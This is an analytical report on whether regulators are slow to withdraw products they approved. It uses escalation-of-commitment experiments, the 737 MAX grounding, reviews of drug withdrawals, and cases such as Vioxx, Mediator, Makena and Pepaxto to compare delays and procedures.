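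An unbiased person also gives weight to earlier beliefs. The mistake is to count them twice, once as a starting point and again when judging the new evidence. Suppose an official thought a product had a 90% chance of being safe when approving it, or odds of 9 to 1. Reports of harm then arrive that are ten times as likely if the product is unsafe as if it is safe. The odds of safety should fall to 0.9 to 1, or about 47%. But if the official's good opinion of the product leads them to judge the reports only three times as likely, the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. If withdrawal is justified below 70%, as in the earlier example, the official will wrongly keep the product on sale.

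Schultze (2012) found a similar effect but traced it to responsibility for the original decision. People who had started a course of action searched for information much as others did, but evaluated it in a way that favoured reinvesting. This bias would lengthen reaction time but not detection time.

### What reduces the effect

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five remedies on senior executives, using a similar case of a failing new product. Between 45% and 100% of the executives carried on with the product, depending on the condition. All 20 academic experts who were given the financial information stopped it.

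| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Better information about the product | Little reduction |
| A stopping rule that executives set for themselves at launch | Little reduction |
| A predetermined stopping rule that executives accepted at launch | Among the most effective |
| A new decision-maker when the time came to stop or continue | Among the most effective, by a small margin the best |

None of the remedies reduced persistence to the control group's level, and even in the control group 14 of 41 executives (34%) kept the product. So some managers will keep a bad product for reasons unrelated to commitment, such as misreading the accounts, and changing the decision-maker will not prevent that.

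The failure of self-set rules matters because they are the easiest remedy to adopt and the one an organisation is most likely to choose. Early optimism could explain the failure, because people who expect a product to succeed may set a limit so generous that bad results don't reach it. Optimism could also explain why better information helped so little, since people were misreading the information they already had.

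A new decision-maker doesn't always help. *Vicarious entrapment* gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who inherited John Kennedy's commitment of 16,000 troops to Vietnam and had raised it to 537,000 near the end of his presidency. Johnson came from the same party and administration as Kennedy. A successor who shares the predecessor's loyalties, or who learns about a product from the file that justified approving it, may be just as optimistic about it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) studied people from a working organisation and found only conditional support for having different people make the first and later decisions. Lowering the risk that the project would fail didn't reduce escalation.

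Accountability, another popular remedy, has fared worse. It requires people to explain how they reached a decision, in the hope that they will think more carefully. *Deescalation strategies* made this remedy well known, but FORRT's entry on the study records a failed replication from 2021. The replicators kept closely to the original materials, found no effect, and then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability.

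### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) originally certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and faulty readings contributed to two crashes. In March 2019, the FAA and other regulators around the world had to respond to the same evidence about the aircraft.

| Date | Event |
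|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA orders airlines to give pilots instructions for this kind of failure |
| 3 December 2018 | FAA staff complete an estimate of the risk of further crashes |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people |
| 11 March 2019 | China and Indonesia ground the aircraft |
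| 12 March 2019 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union follow |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada grounds the aircraft, and the FAA does so a few hours later |

On 12 March the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify doing so. The next day the FAA cited evidence from the crash site and improved satellite tracking, which showed similarities to the Lion Air flight.

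The order of events fits the lock-in view, but there are other explanations. The FAA might have waited for data even if another regulator had certified the aircraft. Canada's behaviour supports this, because it also waited for the satellite data although it wasn't the original certifier. The FAA was also close to Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work for the agency, and that closeness could have slowed the FAA down even if another country had approved the aircraft first.

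Other countries may also have had less to lose by grounding the aircraft. Boeing is an American company, and China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time. The difference can't be only in disruption to airlines, since Chinese airlines had more than 90 of the aircraft and American airlines had about 74.

The comparison is also imperfect because the other regulators had approved the 737 MAX too, mostly by relying on the FAA's work, so all of them had a sign-off to defend. The FAA grounded the aircraft only about two days after China did. The much longer delay was between the two crashes, when every regulator let the aircraft fly for more than four months.

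During those months the FAA had evidence that the public didn't. In December it estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing changed the software. A House of Representatives committee made the estimate public a year later. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and in March the FAA still expected the fix by April.

That figure is less damning than it sounds, because it covers decades of flying by a much larger fleet. Suppose it means 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each. Fifteen crashes would then be one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. If 350 aircraft flew for five months while they waited for the fix, that would be about 146 aircraft-years, with roughly a 1.5% chance of a crash. People could reasonably disagree about whether that risk was acceptable, given the cost of grounding the fleet.

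The weak point was the estimate's assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly if the software failed. If only 90 in 100 did, the chance of a crash in those five months would be about 14%. Boeing had designed the software on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly, and the FAA had accepted this when it certified the aircraft. This belief may therefore have shaped how the FAA judged the evidence against it, which is the mistake Biyalogorsky and colleagues found in the managers they studied. This is the best evidence for lock-in in the episode, but no other regulator made its own estimate from the same information, so nobody knows what an outsider would have assumed about pilots.

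The FAA was also early to let the aircraft fly again. It lifted its grounding order in November 2020, the European Union followed in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Attachment to the original approval could explain this too, but so could closeness to Boeing or the FAA's detailed knowledge of the repair.

### From individuals to agencies

Most of these experiments asked one person to spend a company's money in a single sitting, with no one's safety at stake. None tested a regulator deciding whether to withdraw a drug or ground an aircraft. Concern for reputation can make an official more or less willing to act on later evidence, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in an agency than in the laboratory.

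Collective approval should weaken any effect of personal responsibility, since a reviewer who wrote one chapter of an assessment has less to justify than the person who signed it. But it may do little about early optimism. In the valve experiment, the participants who only advised the boss were in much the same position as that reviewer, and they too tended to let their first opinion shape how they read the new figures. A committee whose members all read the same favourable file could share the same bias even if none of them felt responsible for the decision.

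An organisation can address embarrassment by moving the decision to someone who had no part in the approval, which is the idea behind separate safety offices in drug regulation. To address optimism as well, that person would need to look at the evidence of harm before reading the case for approval, or at least get independent advice from someone who had done so. No experiment described here tested this arrangement, but it follows from what Biyalogorsky and colleagues found.

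Staff turnover can help test how much officials' commitment to their own decisions contributes to lock-in. Officials retire or change jobs while their approvals stay in force, so fewer of the people who approved an old product still work at the agency. If personal commitment were the main cause of lock-in, regulators should find it easier to withdraw old products than recent ones, given equally strong evidence and equal reversal costs. If they are just as slow with products approved thirty years ago, the cause is more likely to be something that outlasts the staff, such as the agency's reputation or the burden of proof.

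## Drugs: how long from first evidence to withdrawal

Drugs withdrawn because they killed people have often stayed on sale for years after the first reported death. Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson of the University of Oxford traced 95 such drugs, withdrawn between 1957 and 2011, in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*. For the 81 launched after 1950, they measured the time from the first reported death to the first withdrawal in any country.

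| Time from first reported death to first withdrawal | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 31 | 38% |
| In the second year | 12 | 15% |
| More than two years | 38 | 47% |

Patients outside the first country to act usually waited longer still.

The delay between the first reported death and withdrawal depended heavily on how the drug killed. It averaged 4 years for drugs that killed at normal doses and 13 years for drugs that killed by overdose, perhaps because officials could blame the misuse and not the drug. The average times from launch to withdrawal were 15 and 35 years respectively. Drugs that killed at normal doses were therefore on sale for an average of roughly 11 years before anyone reported a death, which was most of their time on the market. A few very old drugs raise these averages. For example, people had used ethyl nitrite since 1850, and the first reported death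 came in 1977.

The same team's larger review covers 462 products withdrawn because of any kind of harmful reaction. It measures reaction time directly, using each product's own dates of first evidence and withdrawal.

| Interval | All 462 products: median years (middle half) | 286 products launched after 1960: median years (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
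| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The delay varied widely. A quarter of the products were withdrawn within about a year of the first report of harm, while another quarter stayed on the market for 15 years or more.

Regulators may have acted on a drug long before it was withdrawn. They can add a warning, tell doctors which patients shouldn't take the drug, or restrict its use. The review of 95 drugs has no data on these steps, so if a regulator added a warning within months of the first evidence but withdrew the drug after ten years, the review would count a ten-year delay. Such steps are far more common than withdrawals. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, published in January 2026, followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on limited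 evidence. The agency later took some safety action on 36 of them, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. It added new warnings to 33, but only two left the market for safety reasons.

### The evidence behind withdrawals

Most withdrawals rested on weak evidence. The evidence against 79 of the 95 drugs linked to deaths came from case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. Case reports were the best evidence for withdrawing 71% of the 462 products, and another 11% were withdrawn because of animal studies. The share withdrawn on the basis of case reports fell from 85% of products launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the later group has only 26 products.

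This fits poorly with what David Graham, the FDA safety scientist, told the Senate in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004). He complained that the FDA treated an approved drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it wasn't, and compared this to leaving the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 80%. The comparison is loose, because a statistical test at the 95% level doesn't give the probability that a drug is harmful. But Graham makes a fair point that a study large enough to pass such a test is often impossible to run. If every regulator had held to that standard, few of the drugs in the Oxford reviews would have been withdrawn. However, the reviews include only drugs that regulators or companies withdrew, and Graham was describing only the FDA.

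### Whether reaction has become faster

Detection has improved, with the first death reported sooner after launch for newer drugs. The time from launch to withdrawal has also shortened, but the delay between the first reported death and withdrawal showed no consistent change over 60 years. The larger review is slightly more encouraging. From 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole list. Some of that difference is due to the selection effect described earlier.

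Reporting rules mostly help with detection. They bring evidence to regulators sooner, but regulators must still decide what to do with it. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a May 2026 comparison of five major regulators, China requires companies to report a death within 24 hours, while the other four allow 15 days.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA wider powers over drugs already on sale, including the power to order new studies. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether the agency then acted sooner. The study followed 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019 and recorded the first withdrawal, new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or public safety notice for each. The best estimate was that the time to a first action fell by 60%, but the uncertainty ranged from an 85% fall to a 7% rise, so the change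 was not statistically significant. Among drugs that had an action within five years of approval, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. All of these times start at approval, so they include both the time taken to detect a harm and the time taken to act on it.

One of their side findings was that, among the more recent drugs, those the FDA had reviewed for more than 400 days had their first safety action in about a sixth of the time that other drugs took. If lock-in made an agency defend an approval harder the more work it had put in, those drugs should have taken longer. But the reviews may have been long because the drugs already looked risky, in which case the reviewers also knew what to watch for.

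### Whether the withdrawals were justified

Slow reaction is only a fault if the drug should have gone. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, in *Post-marketing regulation of medicines withdrawn from the market because of drug-attributed deaths*, went back to 83 drugs, leaving out deaths from overdose, and judged each first withdrawal by four questions:

- Could doctors identify the patients at risk?
- Could they monitor patients for early signs of the harm?
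- Could they prevent it?
- Did the drug still do more good than harm across everyone who took it?

If all the answers were no, withdrawal was the right response. Otherwise a warning or a restriction might have been enough. By this standard, 80 of the 83 withdrawals (96%) were justified. Clozapine, an antipsychotic that can destroy white blood cells, was one of the three exceptions because doctors can watch for this with blood tests and the drug did more good than harm.

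The 96% is less reassuring than it looks because the method assumes that the drug caused the deaths. Later research is a better check. Researchers studied the suspected link for 57 of the drugs and confirmed it for 52. Only 12 of the drugs had such a study before the year of withdrawal, so regulators mostly acted first and turned out to be right. Nobody seems to have studied the link for the other 26 drugs. A few results also depended on who funded the research. Publicly funded research found that sertindole, another antipsychotic, raised the risk of heart problems, while studies funded by its manufacturer found no increase, and the drug went back on sale.

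Onakpoya and colleagues also found no relationship between the number of reported deaths and the speed of withdrawal. The number of deaths ranged from 1 to 1,300, with a median of 9. Regulators may still respond to deaths. More deaths should prompt faster action, but slower action also allows more deaths, and the two effects could cancel out.

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is the best-documented case of a regulator acting too soon. The FDA gave it a boxed warning about heart problems, then retracted the warning six years later. By then, according to the business school Chicago Booth, use had fallen by 78% within 15 months and annual sales had dropped from $3 billion to $183 million. Sales never recovered, and some patients had to take drugs that may have suited them less well. *Enhancing Regulatory Decision-Making for Postmarket Drug Safety* (Ahuja, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) later examined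 the records of more than 320,000 diabetes patients treated by the US veterans' health service and found no link between the drug and the two harms behind the warning. The same method supported two other FDA warnings, about statins and the heart drug atenolol.

Rosiglitazone is also on the list of 83 drugs as a justified withdrawal because other regulators took it off the market. So at least one of the 80 is open to serious dispute.

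To reduce delay, the Oxford team proposes suspending a drug temporarily while investigators look into the deaths. This worked for natalizumab, which returned to the market with safeguards. But the rosiglitazone case suggests that a suspension may not be temporary in practice, because doctors and patients who have switched to another drug have little reason to switch back.

### Vioxx

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers such as naproxen. Merck tested this in VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients that also produced the first strong evidence that the drug harmed the heart.

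| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives the VIGOR results: 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% on naproxen |
| 2001 | The FDA's outside advisers review the heart risk and recommend collecting more data |
| April 2002 | The FDA adds the heart risk to the label, outside the "Warnings" section, and advises against long-term use of the high dose |
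| March 2004 | A study of patient records finds a higher risk of heart attack than with a competing drug, at both high and low doses |
| August 2004 | Graham's own study finds the same. The FDA approves Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis |
| 28 September 2004 | Merck tells the FDA that it will withdraw Vioxx, after a trial against placebo finds more heart attacks and strokes |

The label change came 22 months after the VIGOR results reached the FDA, and the withdrawal after four years and three months.

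VIGOR had no placebo group, because arthritis patients couldn't be left in pain. This let Merck argue that Vioxx was harmless and that naproxen protected the heart. To explain a fivefold difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), which pooled the available studies after the withdrawal, estimated that it prevented about one in seven. At that rate, the VIGOR figures would still make Vioxx about four times as risky as taking nothing (5 × 0.86 = 4.3). Across all the trials finished by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as those on other painkillers or placebo (range of uncertainty 1.2 to 4.3). The paper concludes that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

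Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA office that had approved the drug, defended the agency at the same Senate hearing as Graham. Some studies of patient records had found a risk and others hadn't, and it is hard in such studies to separate a drug's effect from the effects of smoking, diabetes and other causes of heart disease. A placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's patients had shown no extra risk after 14 months. The FDA therefore waited for longer placebo-controlled trials.

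That was a respectable reason to wait, but much of the evidence already existed. By December 2000, Merck's pooled placebo-controlled trials showed about twice the risk of death or a harmful blood clot, although chance could still explain the difference. By April 2002, the month of the label change, the pooled increase in risk was 39%, with a range from 7% to 80%. These calculations were made after the withdrawal, and some of the trials were unpublished, but Merck had the data and could have kept a running total without enrolling new patients.

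The delay in withdrawing rofecoxib was mostly time spent reacting to evidence, so more monitoring would have helped less than a faster response. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, found that the records of British family doctors could have revealed the drug's cardiovascular risk by May 2001, within two years of launch. The FDA had received the VIGOR results 11 months before that.

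Graham blamed the approving office for it. He testified that when his study led him to conclude that nobody should take high-dose Vioxx, the head of the Office of New Drugs suggested he change the conclusion because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. By his account, a director from the office that had approved Vioxx asked him, at a meeting eight days before the drug left the market, why he had even thought to study the question, since the director believed the label change had settled it. Kweder said instead that colleagues had raised ordinary questions about the study's methods and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily.

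If Graham's account is right, it is some of the most direct evidence of lock-in in any drug case. By then officials were defending the 2002 label as much as the 1999 approval, which suggests that each partial response to evidence of harm can become another decision to defend. But the FDA wasn't alone in being slow. European regulators had also approved Vioxx in 1999, and Merck, not a regulator, finally withdrew it worldwide. Merck had known the VIGOR results from the start and kept selling the drug.

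Graham estimated in his study that the drug caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Using the risks seen in Merck's trials, he raised the estimate to between 88,000 and 139,000. The estimates cover all five years the drug was on the market, so an earlier withdrawal would have prevented only some of these cases.

### Mediator

The French company Servier sold benfluorex in France as Mediator for 33 years. Servier marketed it for diabetes and high blood fats, but doctors also prescribed it widely for weight loss. About five million people in France received it, according to the patients' association Fédération des diabétiques.

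| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | The French health ministry authorises Mediator, which goes on sale in 1976 |
| 1995 | A study links appetite suppressants to a rare, fatal lung disease. France restricts two related Servier drugs, the fenfluramines, but not Mediator |
| 1997 | France suspends the fenfluramines |
| 1998 | Italy tells the European medicines agency of its doubts about Mediator |
| 2003 | Mediator leaves the Spanish market, and then the Italian |
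| November 2009 | France suspends Mediator |
| June 2010 | The European agency bans it for good because it damages heart valves |

The French government's inspectors considered the 1995 decision the crucial mistake. Bensadon, Marie and Morelle (2011), in *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR®*, explain that the body turns both benfluorex and the fenfluramines into the same active substance, norfenfluramine. At the prescribed doses, the drugs produced similar amounts of it in the blood, so evidence against one also counted against the others. But the French medicines agency restricted only drugs authorised as appetite suppressants, and Mediator, the brand name of benfluorex, was authorised for a different use. In the same months, the health ministry banned benfluorex from medicines mixed by pharmacists, on the grounds that it was an appetite suppressant.

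The approval had put the drug in a category, and twenty years later that category determined which evidence officials thought relevant. This kind of lock-in doesn't require anyone to be defending an earlier choice, and the experiments on escalation don't capture it. The agency that made the mistake in 1995 had existed only since 1993, so attachment to the 1974 decision is an unlikely cause. It can't be ruled out entirely, because French officials rechecked all such old authorisations between 1985 and the late 1990s, as European law required.

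The agency's defence was that it had few reports to act on. It had put Mediator under surveillance after the fenfluramines were withdrawn. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les faits et les spéculations* reports that by the end of 2005 the agency knew of only five cases of heart-valve disease, and that the lung disease was no more common among users than in the general population. The count of valve cases reached 12 by the end of 2008 and 45 by the time Mediator was withdrawn. A second inspectors' report, *Rapport sur la pharmacovigilance et gouvernance de la chaîne du médicament* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011), put the deaths at between 500 and 2,000. With deaths on that scale, five known cases suggest that the monitoring system missed nearly all of the harm, so part of the delay was detection time.

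The agency had other warnings. The independent drug bulletin Prescrire questioned Mediator's balance of harm and benefit in 1997 and repeated its warnings from 2003 onwards. In 2006 a critic complained that France was still selling a drug that had left the Spanish market. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'étrange confusion de l'ancien directeur de l'Afssaps*, the agency's head replied that sales had stopped that April. Sales continued for more than three years, and the inspectors couldn't explain the error. A study by a hospital in Brest and a new clinical trial finally led the agency to act. *Mediator*, the report of the French Senate's inquiry (Hermange, 2011), credits whistleblowers with the decisive role.

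France reacted about 14 years after the 1995 study, 11 years after Italy's warning and more than six years after the drug left the Spanish market. *La responsabilité de l'Agence européenne du médicament pointée du doigt*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that the inspectors concluded the drug should have been withdrawn by 1999 and blamed the European agency as well for letting the matter stall. Servier rejected the inspectors' conclusions about its own role.

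Fedaiisf's *Jacques Servier*, an article from an Italian federation of drug sales representatives, states that Spain withdrew the drug in March 2003 and that Italy followed a few months later. Hermange, however, describes a failure to renew the authorisation in both countries. If that is right, the approvals lapsed, and no official in Madrid or Rome had to declare that an earlier decision was wrong. The drug stayed on sale in France for six more years, but that gap may be due partly to renewal dates, and not only to how each regulator judged the evidence.

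### Different speeds on the same evidence

Mediator is an extreme example of how drugs often stay on sale in some countries after others withdraw them. Of the 462 products, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries changed the label but kept it on sale. The diabetes drug troglitazone, sold in America as Rezulin, could destroy the liver. It left the British market in December 1997, but the FDA kept it on sale until March 2000, relying on warnings and liver tests that Graham called "utterly ineffective".

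Prior approval doesn't explain these differences, because each country that withdrew a drug had first allowed it on the market. France was Servier's home country, so, as with the FAA and Boeing, the delay could be due to closeness to a national company just as easily as to pride in the approval. Elsewhere the cause is often a lack of money, because a regulator without the staff to study its own reports has to wait for another country's decision. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* found significantly fewer withdrawals in Africa and Asia, and *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*, published in 2025, found that most safety actions in those countries originated in richer ones.

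One older comparison seems to count against lock-in, but the timing of American launches could also explain it. The Oxford team cites a study of 26 drugs withdrawn in Britain or the United States between 1971 and 1992. The United States approved drugs more slowly and strictly, yet withdrew them sooner after launch. Slow approval meant that Americans often got a drug after patients elsewhere had already been taking it, so evidence of harm could arrive soon after the American launch. The withdrawal would then look quick even if the FDA reacted no faster than the British regulator.

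Reaction to evidence of harm is often slow, but these data cannot show that approval is the cause, because every drug in them had been allowed on the market. The oldest drugs in the reviews are the closest to unapproved products, since many went on sale before modern approval laws. The median reaction time was six years for all 462 products and three for those launched after 1960, so it must have been more than six for the older ones. If approval slowed reaction, the older drugs would be expected to have shorter reaction times. The comparison is weak, though, because for much of the time these drugs were on sale, many countries had no regulator with the power to withdraw them.

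## Who must prove harm after approval, and who decides

A harmful drug may stay on sale for years because officials are defending their own approval, or because the law makes approvals slow to undo. Cases in which the office that approved a drug later asked for its withdrawal help to separate these explanations, because the office's reluctance can't explain any delay after the request. The FDA's drug centre, which approves most medicines in the United States, has made several such requests since 2010.

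### How the burden of proof shifts

Before approval, the maker must show that a drug is safe and supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that it works. If officials are unsure, the drug stays off the market.

To withdraw an approved drug, the FDA must first notify the maker of its proposal, give its legal grounds and offer a hearing. The FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026) concerns Tavneos, a drug for inflamed blood vessels. The FDA proposes to withdraw it on the grounds that new information leaves it without substantial evidence that it works, and that the maker's application contained untrue statements. The law also lets the FDA withdraw a drug on safety grounds.

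As written, these rules favour the FDA more than Graham's complaint about 95% certainty suggests. Officials don't have to prove that a drug is useless or that it kills people. When the FDA banned enrofloxacin, a poultry antibiotic that bred resistant bacteria, it explained that its officials only had to raise serious questions about safety with new evidence, and that the maker then had to show the drug was safe. But the case took nearly five years, from a proposal in October 2000 to withdrawal in September 2005, and the maker could sell the drug throughout.

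The bigger change at approval is in who gains from delay. Once a drug is approved, its maker can keep earning from it while arguing with officials, which it could not do before. Suppose a drug brings in $5 million a month in profit and fighting a withdrawal costs $20 million. A maker that is certain to lose would still profit from fighting if the proceedings lasted more than four months, and would gain $130 million if they lasted 30 months.

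Most makers still withdraw the drug before they are ordered to. Fortune (2023) reported that companies had done so in nearly every case where the FDA had approved a drug on promising early results and then made clear that it would order its removal. Makers need the FDA's goodwill for their next product, as Carpenter and Ezell argue, and few want to be known for selling a drug that failed its trial.

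### Emergency powers

The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug poses an "imminent hazard" to public health, and hold the hearing afterwards. The Secretary can't delegate this decision to the FDA.

Secretaries have hardly ever used the power. The standard example is phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Joseph Califano, whose department then oversaw the FDA, suspended it in July 1977, but gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments. The FDA completed the ordinary withdrawal in November 1978, about a year after the emergency order had ended general sales.

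The power may be rarely used because a cabinet member must first declare an emergency, and most evidence of harm builds up too gradually to justify that. The threat of its use may also lead makers to withdraw their products first.

The FDA can itself suspend the licences of vaccines and other biological products. On 22 August 2025 it suspended the licence of Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, with immediate effect after reports of serious illness in people who had received it. The head of the FDA's vaccine centre had arrived that May, after the vaccine's approval in 2023, so this could be another example of a newcomer acting faster than a predecessor would have. About two weeks before the suspension, under an acting head of the centre, the FDA had lifted a pause on giving the vaccine to older people.

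The FDA can also act quickly by asking a company to stop shipping a product. In July 2025, after patients died of liver failure, it asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, its gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. Sarepta refused on 18 July but gave in three days later. On 28 July the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could still walk.

### Three drugs that failed their follow-up trials

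Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if the maker then runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. A failed trial is by itself a legal ground for withdrawal. The maker therefore bears more of the burden of proof than it would after an ordinary approval.

The FDA has had to force the withdrawal of an accelerated approval three times, according to Tobolowsky and Butler (2024) in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*. Avastin lost its approval for breast cancer in 2011 but stayed on sale for other cancers. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, left the market in 2023. Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, lost its approval in 2024.

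| Step | Avastin | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | February 2008 | 3 February 2011 | 26 February 2021 |
| Follow-up results available | November 2009 | March 2019 | 7 May 2021 |
| Outside advisers vote against the drug | July 2010 (12–1) | October 2019 (9–7) | September 2022 (14–2) |
| Drug centre proposes withdrawal | December 2010 | 5 October 2020 | 7 July 2023 |
| Hearing or meeting | June 2011 | 17–19 October 2022 | 2 October 2023 |
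| Final decision | November 2011 | 6 April 2023 | 23 February 2024 |
| **Results to proposal** | **13 months** | **19 months** | **26 months** |
| **Proposal to decision** | **11 months** | **30 months** | **7½ months** |

The drug centre had more reason than usual to defend its approval of Avastin for breast cancer, because it had approved the drug even though its outside advisers voted 5–4 against. The first trial suggested that Avastin delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months. In the follow-up trials the delay was one to three months, and patients didn't live longer. The centre then proposed to withdraw its approval, and the maker, Genentech, forced a public hearing. Advisers at the hearing voted 6–0 against keeping the breast cancer approval, and the head of the FDA agreed.

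Makena is the clearest case of delay caused by procedure. Its follow-up trial had nearly four times as many patients as the original trial and found no benefit for babies and no reduction in premature births. The drug centre proposed withdrawal, and the maker, later bought by Covis, asked for a hearing nine days later. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, described the steps up to and including the hearing:

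- The maker received extra time and filed its evidence in December 2020.
- The FDA granted the hearing in August 2021, ten months after the request.
- The two sides spent another 14 months preparing. They argued over documents, and Witten settled the questions for the advisers and consulted both sides on what expertise the committee needed.
- The hearing lasted three days.
The FDA announced its final decision in April 2023, five and a half months after the hearing. Covis had conceded at the hearing that the follow-up trial hadn't confirmed the benefit, and the advisers agreed by 15 votes to none. The legal ground for withdrawal was therefore never in dispute. But the law says that the FDA "may" withdraw a drug on that ground, so the maker could still argue that it shouldn't. Covis pointed out that the new trial had enrolled most of its patients outside the United States, and that they were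 at lower risk than those in the first trial. The drug centre checked whether higher-risk women had benefited and found no sign of it.

The centre spent 30 of the 49 months between the trial results and the final decision trying to remove Makena from the market. Attachment to its earlier approval can't explain that part of the delay, although the pandemic may explain some of it. The cause of the other 19 months, before the centre proposed removal, is less clear. Officials may have been reluctant, but their advisers were also closely divided, and officials who expect a long dispute have good reason to prepare their case carefully. A slow hearing procedure can therefore cause delay even before anyone uses it.

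The new procedure came too late for Makena. Congress changed the rules in December 2022, but exempted cases that were already under way.

### What the 2022 reform changed

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act replaced the hearing with a written appeal and a meeting with the head of the FDA or a deputy chosen for the case. The maker can still ask for a meeting of outside advisers if the FDA hasn't already held one, and the public can comment. The FDA can now also require the follow-up trial to be under way before it approves a drug. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what counts as under way.

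The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto. The maker, Oncopeptides, appealed four weeks after the proposal. The drug centre replied within five weeks of the appeal, and the two sides met in early October. Peter Marks, the official responsible for the decision, made it in February and later called the process more streamlined. Pink Sheet (2024) quoted him as saying that everyone had known what they needed to do and when.

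The reform may explain only part of the drop from 30 months to seven and a half, because Oncopeptides had little to gain from delay. The FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) notes that the company had stopped marketing the drug in the United States in October 2021, at the agency's request, and asked the FDA to withdraw the approval. The company changed its mind about the approval in January 2022 but did not resume sales. A maker with a profitable drug might use every step of the new procedure and then go to court. The Avastin case took only 11 months under the old rules, so the old procedure wasn't always as slow as it was with Makena.

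The reform also didn't shorten the period before the proposal, which was longer for Pepaxto than for either of the other drugs. Part of that delay came from the company changing its mind, which led the FDA to cancel a meeting of advisers and hold it 11 months later. Officials may also have seen less urgency because the drug was off the market. Patients were protected well before the final date, since sales stopped five and a half months after the FDA received the trial results.

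Pepaxto also shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Patients on the drug lived for a median of 19.7 months, compared with 25.0 months on the comparison treatment. But the estimated effect on the risk of death ranged from a 15% fall to a 44% rise, so the trial hadn't proved that the drug shortened lives. If the FDA had needed proof of harm at the usual 95% standard, Pepaxto could have kept its approval. The FDA withdrew it because Oncopeptides couldn't confirm a benefit, and treated the possible harm as a reason not to wait for another trial.

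Oncopeptides argued that it had confirmed a clinical benefit. Under the analysis plan agreed with the FDA, Pepaxto's effect in delaying the cancer fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). The company then reassessed 29 patients in the comparison group and got a significant result (p = 0.032). Marks rejected the argument because a company that can choose its analysis after seeing the results can often find one that favours its drug.

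### Ordinary approvals

Most drugs have ordinary approvals, which the 2022 reform doesn't cover. The FDA's attempt to withdraw two generic versions of Concerta, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, shows how long the ordinary procedure can take.

In November 2014 the FDA concluded that two makers of generic Concerta hadn't shown that their tablets worked in the same way as the original. It gave them six months to supply better data or withdraw the tablets. Neither maker did either, according to the FDA's *Methylphenidate Hydrochloride Extended Release Tablets (generic Concerta) made by Mallinckrodt and Kudco*. In October 2016 the FDA formally proposed withdrawing approval for the tablets of one maker, Kremers Urban, and gave it a month to request a hearing (Federal Register, 2016). Pink Sheet's *FDA Pushing Forward With Withdrawal Of Two Concerta Generics* (2016) judged that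 both makers seemed ready to contest withdrawal.

Almost ten years later, in August 2026, RAPS's *Recon* reported that the FDA had granted a hearing, which had not yet taken place. The FDA, which had originally approved the product, had wanted it off the market for a decade.

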